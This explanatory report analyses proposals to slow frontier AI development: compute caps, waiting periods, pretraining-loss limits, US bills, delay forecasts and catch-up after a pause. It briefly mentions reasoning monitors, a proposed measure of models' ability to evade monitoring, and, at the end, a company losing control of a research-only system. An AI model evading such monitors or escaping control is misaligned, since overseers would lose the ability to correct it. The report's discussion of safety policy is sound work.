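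Most proposals from late 2026 are for pacing, which slows development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but wants companies to slow down enough to steer safely. The new proposals are more specific about what to restrict. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) point out that any real slowdown has to reduce an input to AI development, such as compute or labour, or make companies use their inputs less efficiently.

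### A cap on compute for capabilities research

Larsen and Dean would restrict compute. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. The company would then keep capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable, below a fixed share of its total compute. Their illustrative company shifts its chips like this:

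| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research covers training runs, experiments, the preparation of training data, and the AI agents that help with any of these. It also includes work that improves both capability and safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) likewise prefer a definition that is too broad to one that is too narrow. They stop short of counting everything an AI company does, though that would be simplest, because they want companies to be free to use their remaining compute for safety research and outside customers.

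Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say they aren't very confident in any one detail of the proposal.

A simple calculation shows where a year could come from. Cutting the example company's share from 64% to 15% divides its research compute by 4.3, which has two effects:

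- Training runs shrink by a factor of 4.3 at once. If effective compute grows 12x a year, as 80,000 Hours estimates, the company needs about seven months to make up that loss.
- Experiments shrink too. In Greenblatt's formula for research speed, dividing experiment compute by 4.3 cuts the speed to 52% of what it was.

If a milestone would arrive $T$ years after January 2027 without a cap, then with the cap it arrives after

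$$t = \frac{T\ln 12 + \ln 4.3}{\ln 4 + 0.52\,\ln 3}$$

years. The top of the fraction is the growth the milestone still requires plus the training compute lost to the cap. The bottom is the growth the company can still achieve each year. Training compute keeps growing 4x a year, because the cap limits a share of a growing total, but algorithms improve at about half their usual rate of 3x.

| Milestone due without a cap | Delay if people do the research | Delay if AI does nearly all of it |
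|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 11 months | 14 months |
| End of 2027 | 12 months | 17 months |
| End of 2028 | 15 months | 23 months |

The last column is higher because AI researchers run on the same capped chips. The cap therefore reduces both labour and experiments by a factor of 4.3, and research slows by the same factor.

For a milestone due at the end of 2027, the first column matches Larsen and Dean's estimate, but the result depends on the inputs. If the company had been spending only 45% of its compute on capabilities, the 12-month delay would fall to nine months. If its training compute grew only 2.6x a year, the same rate as the world's stock of AI compute, the delay would rise to about 16 months. The starting share may soon not have to be a guess. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of compute as one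 of three figures for the public to track, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

All these delays assume that every leading company adopts the cap at the same time. If a company with nearly equal models stayed out, the cap would delay the first SAR only by the amount of time that company was behind. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent disaster, and would use it to set up a more lasting policy.

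A cap could even bring some economic effects forward, although it would delay the next model's capabilities. The example company ends up with about 2.7 times as much compute for customers, which would help considerably while chips are scarce because firms could use existing models more.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next one

A waiting period restricts AI labour rather than compute. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei describes this experimental wait as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He wants the law to impose restrictions of 60 to 90 days,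 according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

The delay to AI progress is shorter than the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research $s$ times as fast as the old one does, a wait of $w$ days costs

$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days of progress.

| Waiting period | New model makes research 1.3x as fast | New model makes research 2x as fast |
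|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 14 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 21 days | 45 days |

The middle column seems more realistic for now. METR's estimates imply that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, but that combines the effect of several model generations, so one new model probably adds much less. If four more generations each made research 1.3 times as fast, the 14-day wait would push the date back by about two weeks in total, and a 90-day wait by about 12 weeks. The delay would grow as AI took over more of the research, though each wait could never add more than its own length.

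Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay runs from November to January and lasts at least six weeks. Its main purpose is to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Amodei says that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. A commenter on the post adds that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which also reduces the labour behind the next model.

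Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness also limits how much one company can delay the date a capability first exists. If Anthropic would have reached SAR two weeks before its nearest rival, a six-week delay moves the first SAR by only two weeks. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the first SAR could come six weeks later, or somewhat less if the company used the idle chips for other research.

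### A limit on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants to pace AI by what companies get out of pretraining instead of what they put in. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads the text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before each one it assigns a probability to what comes next. If it gave the $i$-th token that actually appeared a probability of $p_i$, its loss over $N$ tokens is

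$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A perfect prediction adds nothing to the loss, and a confident mistake adds a lot. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. A loss of 0.90 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.70 is like choosing between two.

Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that companies should compare theirs. He expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He therefore proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

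A limit in that range could start to matter soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 suggest that the trend was at about 0.87 when the acceleration began. At the new pace, loss would reach 0.70 around March 2027; at the old pace, it would have taken until late 2033. OpenAI may reach 0.70 earlier with models it hasn't released.

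After that, the length of the delay would depend on when researchers met the monitoring milestone. If they met it in two months, the limit would delay progress by at most two months. If they never met it, companies would have to keep making progress in other ways.

How much progress they could make in other ways is Kaplan's first objection. Loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning (RL), which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures from his comparison, which uses a capability index called AECI:

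| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below o1 and o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. Leading models had been gaining about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If AECI uses a similar scale, o3 was about a year and a half of progress ahead of GPT-4o, with almost no change in loss.

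Kaplan's second objection is that companies can change a model's measured loss without changing what the model can do, by changing how they set up training or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. Auditors would notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. A company might also have good reasons to train for something other than predicting the next token.

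Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on RL, which he thinks could be the more dangerous way to make models capable. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies could use a slowdown to find better training methods.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Each tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can currently compare how fast the models' losses fall but not the losses themselves. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. This seems fixable, since companies could count loss per character instead, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test.

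The objection about RL is the most serious for forecasting. Larsen and colleagues support a loss limit as one part of a slowdown, but they think RL could plausibly turn an existing pretrained model into a SAR. If so, the limit might not delay SAR at all. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measure would detect faster progress from either pretraining or RL.

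### Bills that would limit speed

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main frontier AI bills before the US Congress in December 2026 that directly addresses pacing. The act would let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". That wording seems broad enough to cover a compute cap, a waiting period or a loss limit. CAISI could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

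The other two bills could still cause delays. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. That would delay the effects date, but the company could use the model for its own research while it waited. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but like the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, it would let the government block dangerous models.

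The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timing. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in early 2027, limits on speed would probably not begin until the second half of 2028. If SAR arrives in 2027, the limits would come too late to delay it, but they might still delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

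A proposed US AI safety bill includes emergency powers to halt a model, which would take effect almost immediately. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes them as targeted powers for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", so they don't amount to a general limit on the pace of AI development. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor.

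### How likely is a long delay?

The grant-maker Macroscopic Ventures asked a panel of Swift Centre forecasters how much deliberate pacing would delay TED-AI. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that the panel gave a 19% chance to a delay of a year or more, whether the pacing is voluntary or required by the US government. A cap like Larsen and Dean's would be about strong enough to cause such a delay if all the leading companies adopted it in time.

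Some forecasters thought voluntary measures might already have caused a month's delay. They expected that longer delays would require government action, because it is harder to get a whole industry to slow down than one or two companies. Government action would be more likely after AI had caused a catastrophe. The panel thought US states were more likely than the federal government to try to slow AI development, but less able to cause a major delay. Federal limits would need the president's support or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress.

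The forecasters disagreed widely about both short and long delays. Four put the chance that the US government would cause a delay of at least one month at 25–30%, and four put it at 55–70%. Those in the lower group tended to expect TED-AI sooner, which would leave the government less time to act. Estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would extend to two years ranged from 17% to 80%. Multiplying these by the panel's 19% chance of a one-year delay gives a 3% to 15% chance of a two-year delay. Much of this disagreement was about how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and whether the two countries would make a deal.

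### From a chance of delay to a later median

Oscar combined the Swift Centre panel's forecast with the AI Futures Project's dates, which assume no more pacing than in the recent past. For each of the project's forecasters, Oscar took the range of TED-AI dates from the August simulations, shifted it to match the forecaster's November views, and added a random delay drawn from the panel's forecast. This made the median date for TED-AI 7 to 9 months later. A median at the end of 2027, for example, would move to between July and September 2028. The AI Futures Project has not endorsed these estimates.

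That may seem a large shift for a 19% chance of a year's delay, and a small example helps to explain it. Suppose TED-AI is equally likely to arrive in any month from January 2027 to December 2030, so the median is the end of 2028. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that pacing adds two years. By the end of 2028, TED-AI has arrived in half of the unpaced cases and none of the paced ones, which gives a 40% chance overall. If $t$ is the number of months from the start of 2027, the new median is where

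$$0.8\times\frac{t}{48} + 0.2\times\frac{t-24}{48} = 0.5$$

which gives $t = 28.8$, or late May 2029. The median has moved by 4.8 months, exactly the average delay (20% of 24 months).

The median arrival date moves by the average delay here because the original dates are evenly spread. If TED-AI were otherwise certain to arrive in December 2028, a 20% chance of delay wouldn't move the median, because there would still be an 80% chance of arrival that month. Real forecasts are spread over many years, so the average delay matters more. In Oscar's calculation, the average delay is about eight months and the median delay about four, and the median date moves by 7 to 9 months, which is close to the average delay.

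The average delay depends heavily on rare, long ones. If the median delay is four months and only 19% of delays last a year or more, those long delays must average roughly two years for the overall average to be eight months. The panel's longest threshold was 24 months, so its answers don't determine how long the worst delays would last. If nearly all the long delays ended within 18 months, the median date for TED-AI would move by less than Oscar calculates.

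Oscar also assumes that pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI would otherwise arrive early or late. In the small example, suppose pacing happens only when TED-AI would otherwise arrive in 2029 or 2030, with a 40% chance in those cases to keep the overall chance at 20%. The median then doesn't move, because every delayed case was already later than the median. If pacing instead happens only when TED-AI would otherwise arrive in 2027 or 2028, the median moves almost seven months later.

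A fast approach to TED-AI would be more alarming and could prompt a quicker response, while a slow one would give governments more time to pass laws. Oscar expects the second effect to be stronger, and the forecasters with the shortest timelines tended to give government pacing the lowest odds. A 7 to 9 month shift in the median is therefore probably somewhat too large, but the chance of a date well into the 2030s may rise by more than Oscar's method implies.

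## Would AI progress catch up after a pause?

A pause that delays one milestone by three years might delay later ones by much less. While AI companies hold back from training more capable models, manufacturers keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. Development could then restart well above the point where it stopped. "Overhang" is the name for this unused room, and some people oppose a pause because of it. Their argument has four steps:

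1. A government or an agreement caps the training of more capable models.
2. During the cap, chips get cheaper and more plentiful, and algorithms improve.
3. The cap ends suddenly, and companies train new models with everything that has built up.
4. AI passes through several levels of capability in quick succession, so people have less time to study each one.

In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman gave hardware overhang as a reason for moving fast. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an essay on the website for the 2025 AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this an excuse, since Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware. His inconsistency doesn't make the argument wrong, though.

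The fourth step depends on how far progress catches up. Suppose a pause lasts from the start of 2028 to the start of 2031, and a milestone would have arrived at the start of 2032 without the pause.

| After the pause | Milestone arrives |
|---|---|
| Growth resumes at the old rate from the lower level | Start of 2035 |
| Progress makes up half the lost time | Mid-2033 |
| Progress returns to its original path within a year | Start of 2032 |

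In the last case, four years of progress happen in one year. In the first case, progress is no faster than before, so step 4 fails. Even a full catch-up doesn't remove all of the delay, because anything that would have arrived in 2029 still can't arrive before 2031.

### The room that builds up in three years

The overhang after a pause of $T$ years is roughly

$$R = h^{T} \times a^{sT} \times k$$

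Here $h$ is the yearly growth in computing power per dollar, and $a$ is the yearly gain from algorithms at their normal speed. The speed of algorithmic progress during the pause is $s$, which ranges from 0 if progress stops to 1 if it continues as usual. The last factor, $k$, accounts for accumulated chips. It is the dollar value of the chips a company could put into one training run after the pause, divided by the dollar value it could put into one before the pause.

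If computing power per dollar grows 1.4x a year, the same budget buys about 2.7x as much computing power after three years. The table combines this with the 3x yearly gain from algorithms that 80,000 Hours uses. The middle columns hold spending on a training run constant ($k=1$). The last two assume that the run's compute grows as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, at 2.6x a year, which makes $k$ about 6.4. The table also converts each overhang into years of normal progress, at 12x a year.

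| Algorithms during the pause | Room, same spending | Years of progress | Room, chips accumulate | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2.7x | 0.4 | 18x | 1.2 |
| Half speed | 14x | 1.1 | 91x | 1.8 |
| Full speed | 74x | 1.7 | 470x | 2.5 |

Three years without a pause would have brought a 1,728-fold increase, so none of these cases returns AI to its original path at once. The last case comes close, and a company could make up the difference by giving a single training run 3.6 times its usual share of the chips.

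Better algorithms would do more than cheaper hardware to help AI progress catch up after a pause, and a cap on training compute might not slow algorithmic progress much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and estimates how much compute each one took to develop. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting developers to eight H100 chips. But the innovations still possible under the cap could account for less than half of the progress, since they could be less valuable in large models.

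In the compute-slowdown model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms improve only as fast as experiments allow, which explains the difference between the rows. A cap on final training runs alone would leave $s$ near 1, while a ban on experiments would bring it to 0. The model also implies some catch-up after a ban ends. The compute available for experiments would have grown while algorithms stood still, so algorithms would improve unusually fast until the two were back in their normal balance.

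### A 64-fold gain in hardware?

Some estimates of the overhang are far larger. One forum commenter, replying to an essay, argued that a three-year pause would let Nvidia release three new generations of gaming chips, each four times as good as the last. A given budget would then buy 64 times as much computing power. The commenter assumed that algorithms would improve by the same factor and that companies would double their spending each year, for a combined increase of about 32,000x.

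Measured prices don't support the figure of 64. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), so the assumption of 1.4x a year is slightly low. At 49% a year, it would grow 3.3x in three years (2.5x to 4.6x across the interval), and a 64-fold gain would take more than ten years.

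However, performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years at that pace would still bring only an 8x gain. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much, so performance per dollar has risen about 37x.

Training compute grows 64-fold in three years at 4x a year, but most of that growth comes from spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5x a year. With three-year gains of 3.3x for hardware, 27x for algorithms and the commenter's own 8x for spending, the total falls from 32,000x to about 700x. The higher estimate of algorithmic progress, 6x a year, would raise it to about 5,700x. That is still a very large jump, but it depends on algorithms and budgets growing at full speed throughout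 the pause.

### Fast cars, optical cables and Prohibition

Evidence from other technologies comes mainly from AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, which searched the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track a technology's cost and production over time, and a set of 21 historical case studies of record performance. The search covered several hundred graphs. A precedent had to show a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, then rapid growth because inputs had improved during the pause. AI Impacts also looked for technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

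The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War drew industry into other work. Apart from a new record in 1947, there was little progress until 1963. By then, private buyers could get jet engines developed for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record that year, and two years of very rapid progress followed. The record did not quite return to its old trend before progress paused again.

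The graph for optical cables looks even more like an overhang, with a pause followed by a complete return to trend, but the pause had an internal cause. Moving to the fourth generation of cables took three simultaneous design changes, whereas most earlier moves had taken one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and invented another.

The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. AI Impacts couldn't find comparable production costs from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. For nuclear power, the evidence is mostly what people expect to happen. Its advocates think lighter regulation could cut construction costs tenfold, back to 1960s levels. Extending the 1960s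 cost trend to the present would imply a millionfold fall, which nobody expects.

AI Impacts concludes that we shouldn't expect overhang by default and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause. Its search supports this less strongly than it seems to, because AI Impacts found very few cases in which an outside force stopped a technology while its main input kept improving. The search therefore mostly shows that such pauses are rare, and in the clearest case, growth sped up afterwards. A commenter later suggested another possible case, the interwar treaties that limited battleships, but the US Navy's huge expansion after 1940 had more to do with the war than with the treaties.

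AI Impacts' explanations are more useful than the count of cases. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later, and the rules are still stricter than they were before it. A ban also drives away investors and students, and students are slower to come back. Finally, a ban may reduce demand for the technology's inputs. A halt in speed record attempts did not slow jet engine development, because fast cars account for almost none of the jet engine market. But AI is a main reason for making advanced chips, so a pause in AI could slow chip development.

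### What would have to happen for AI to catch up

Zach Stein-Perlman breaks the problem into four questions in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, written in 2023:

- After a pause in larger training runs, does growth merely resume, or does it return to where it would have been?
- Does the restriction end suddenly, or does the government lift it gradually?
- How much does AI progress itself speed up further progress?
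- How bad is progress that comes late but fast?

On the first question, he expects an answer in the middle, and suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of its size in 2018. With algorithms improving 3x a year, the same compute would have been roughly a hundredth as effective. Having the chips is therefore not enough to return a company to its original path. Practice also matters, because a company would do better at a training run of $10^{28}$ operations if it had completed one of $10^{27}$ the year before.

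Whether a large overhang leads to a large jump depends on whether and how the cap ends. If the cap is permanent and nobody can evade it, the overhang has no effect. If the cap rises a little each year, companies can use the overhang in stages. If it expires on a fixed date or a court strikes it down, they can use all of the overhang at once.

Feedback, his third question, makes a full catch-up less likely. More capable AI brings in revenue, attracts investors and researchers, produces useful data and helps with research. During a pause, a company misses much of this. Stein-Perlman wrote before AI did much AI research, so the loss would be bigger now. METR found that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which implies that researchers stuck with old models would fall further behind each year. Once training resumed, though, the same feedback would speed up the recovery.

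The forum comment about Nvidia was a reply to *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 essay that distinguishes the claim that overhang makes a pause harmful overall from the weaker claim that it makes a pause less helpful than it first appears. The essay argues that the stronger claim is hard to support, because an indirect effect of the pause would have to outweigh the direct one. If superintelligence would otherwise have arrived during the pause, the pause has certainly gained time.

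The author's main argument is that if AI companies couldn't train larger models, they would want fewer chips, data centres and researchers, so suppliers would invest less in all of them. Much of the work also has to happen in order, so it could take nearly as long after a pause as it would have without one. A pause would leave less time for studying advanced models only if companies then used up the overhang faster than they would otherwise have made the same progress. The author thinks that progress would take only a couple of years without a pause, so companies would have to make it within months.

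Several commenters replied that training frontier models isn't the only source of demand for chips. Nvidia had grown by selling graphics cards to gamers, and companies would still want chips to run existing models. Manufacturers also plan years ahead, so a pause might not reduce their research for some time. Another commenter thought the disagreement was mainly about the type of pause, and that about 90% of the overhang problem would remain if companies stopped only their largest training runs and all other research continued.

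The point about gaming is weaker now, since nearly all of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres. The point about running existing models looks much stronger than it did in 2023, because AI companies now have customers who want more computing power than they can get and would keep paying for it during a ban on training.

### What the pause restricts

| Restriction | Algorithms during the pause | Chips during the pause | Likely catch-up |
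|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs only | Near full speed | Accumulate | Large |
| All capabilities research | Almost stop | Accumulate, serving customers | Partial |
| Chip production | Continue, but more slowly | Stop accumulating | Small |

A cap on the largest training runs comes closest to the situation in the overhang argument. Companies could still test new methods on small models, build better tools around existing models and save the results for later. After three years, the overhang would be close to the value in the bottom row of the earlier table.

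A cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research is also easy to reverse. By the same simple calculation, Larsen and Dean's 15% cap would leave their example company almost ten months behind its original path after a year. If the cap then ended, the company could resume full-size training runs and would be only two to three months behind after completing one.

If a pause stops all capabilities research, companies build up less that could help them catch up afterward. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a simple version of such a pause, in which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers. They couldn't run experiments or train frontier models, though engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies might generate training data to use later.

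Even so, the chips that accumulate would make later research faster. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, derives the size of this effect in Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. He models the period between an Automated Coder and TED-AI, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with its square root, so it doubles every year if AI's ability stays the same. If a company stops research for 12 months, starting $z$ months into the period, it reaches TED-AI at month $t$, where

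$$2^{t/12} = 2^{18/12} + 2^{z/12}$$

The last term is the research the company missed, which it has to make up with its larger stock of chips. If the pause comes at the start, the company finishes in month 23, five months late. If the pause starts in month 12, the company finishes nine months late, because it has less time left to catch up. If compute grew only 2.6x a year, as the world's stock does, the early pause would delay the company by between six and seven months.

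This is a partial catch-up even though research stopped completely. The catch-up is probably too fast, because in the model the company loses no staff or investors and keeps accumulating chips on schedule. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar assumptions to a pause agreed between two countries. At the start of the pause, the country six months behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years of accumulating chips, it could do so in under six months.

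Longer pauses have more extreme effects. AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for a deal between the United States and China, would hold back software from about 2030 while letting compute grow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* works out what would happen if the deal collapsed. Compute would have grown about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the extra compute could take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

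Those durations depend heavily on how research speed responds to compute. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan, 100 times the compute makes research 10 times as fast instead of 25, and the same explosion would take about five weeks. Training each new model also takes time, however many chips a company has. The one-day figure is therefore hard to take literally, though progress after a collapse in 2033 would probably still be much faster than anyone has seen.

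Forethought would prefer to halt chip and fab construction and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. That would leave few extra chips to exploit if the deal failed. If compute didn't grow for three years but algorithms kept improving at full speed, the total gain would be 27-fold instead of 1,728-fold, leaving AI about 1.7 years behind its original path. The gap would be larger if too few experiments slowed algorithmic progress. Companies couldn't close it quickly, because a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years to build. Growth would therefore restart from a lower level, and possibly more slowly than before at first.

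The opposite choice also has advantages. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that inspectors can monitor chips, while algorithms leak to secret projects. Extra chips also make it practical to use safer but less efficient methods. Plan A deals with the overhang by putting new American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival country could easily destroy them if the deal broke down. Forethought doubts that either government would destroy them, since the economic cost would be immediate and enormous.

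### Few idle chips

The 2023 essay treated that year's chip shortage as very strong evidence against a sharp jump after a pause. It argued that if manufacturers expanded cautiously during a boom, they would surely be more cautious after losing some of their biggest customers. A commenter replied that the shortage might only reflect physical limits on how fast anyone can build chip factories. The 2026 shortage fits the commenter's explanation better, because demand has kept up even as suppliers have expanded. Those suppliers would still have buyers if training stopped.

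An overhang can exist even though the shortage also leaves few chips idle. When a pause ends, a company can move chips from serving customers to training, or rent chips that others have been using. The amount of computing power that exists and the cost of taking it from its current users limit $k$.

By that measure, there is already a lot of room. Epoch AI puts the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. That data centre could complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations, more than most of 2026's Claude models needed, in about two days, and a run nearly 50 times as large in three months. Companies presumably don't train models at that scale because they get more from using the compute for experiments and customers, and perhaps because they don't yet know how to use so much of it well. The same reasons would apply after a pause, so companies might not use all the extra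 room straight away.

The shortage matters most for short pauses. After six months, the world's chip stock would be only about 1.6 times as large, and customers would already be using most of the new chips. To catch up, a company would have to break contracts or turn away revenue. After three years, the stock would be 18 times as large, and a company could multiply the size of its training runs while serving many more customers.

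## Does delay reduce the risk from advanced AI or only postpone it?

Delay lowers the risk from advanced AI only if the world becomes better prepared in the meantime. Researchers could find better ways to get AI systems to do what people intend, which is known as alignment. Companies could protect their models from theft, governments could set up institutions able to stop a dangerous project, and rival states could agree on limits. If none of this happens, people gain some extra years but then face the same danger.

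### Risk that builds up and risk that comes all at once

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separates risks by how they depend on time. A *state risk* builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. Nuclear war is a state risk because each year adds another chance of it. A *transition risk* comes once, with a particular change. The main one here is that the makers of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, might fail to control it. Waiting adds to state risk, and it lowers transition risk only if people use the time well.

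Suppose the transition risk is 10% today and safety work cuts it by a tenth of itself each year. A year's delay brings it to 9%, which saves one percentage point. A second year brings it to 8.1%, which saves slightly less. Against this, someone deciding whether to wait has to set whatever goes wrong during the year, including any catastrophe that a well-behaved superintelligence would have prevented. Let $p$ be the transition risk, $r$ the rate at which it falls, and $\delta$ the yearly chance of such a catastrophe. The chance of surviving both dangers is highest if people go ahead when

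$$\frac{r\,p}{1-p} = \delta$$

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) attributes this rule to a 2021 model by Binder. In the example, it is worth waiting about 22 years if the yearly risk is 0.1%, but only about 16 months if it is 1%.

Both inputs are guesses, and AI itself affects them. Bostrom thinks AI just short of human level could make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people produce new bioweapons, and a pause at that level would prolong the danger. Amodei objects to treating the transition risk as a fixed probability, because he thinks it depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do. Those choices determine $r$ in the equation, and most of the disagreement about pausing is about how large $r$ is and when it is largest.

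### What each kind of delay buys

| Source of delay | Date it moves | Who gains time | Does safety research slow too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute shortage | Both | Governments and outside researchers | Yes, where it needs the same chips |
| Weak revenue | Both, though capabilities only after a year or two | Governments, and rivals with state funding | Probably, since it earns little directly |
| Slow adoption | Mainly the effects date | Workers, schools and regulators | Not much, but evidence from real use arrives later |
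| Waiting periods | Capability date, by weeks or months | Safety staff and outside evaluators | No, they can study the new model while it waits |
| International pause | Both, possibly by years | Every country that takes part | Partly, since there are no newer models to study |

Shortages of chips and money are poor safety measures because a company might respond by cutting its safety research rather than its experiments on new models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can either raise or lower the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe once it exists. By the same logic, a shortage would always delay AGI but could make its arrival either safer or more dangerous.

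Risk also rises when the same total resources are spread over more firms, because the firms put more of those resources into speed. A chip shortage that pushed weak companies out of the race might therefore improve safety more than one that left ten equally matched companies competing for chips.

Waiting periods would delay AI much less than a long compute shortage, but they give time to safety researchers, who are best placed to use it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months. During each wait, safety researchers could check the finished model for problems before it helped build its successor, whereas a two-month delay caused by late chips would give them nothing new to examine.

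### Slow customers and fast laboratories

Slow adoption postpones AI's benefits, and the public's experience of AI, more than it postpones dangerous capabilities, because an AI company with willing investors can use new models in its own research long before most customers adopt them. Mowshowitz distinguishes the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from the capability date and the effects date. If a company lost control of a system that it used only for research, the point of no return could come before most people had noticed any effects.

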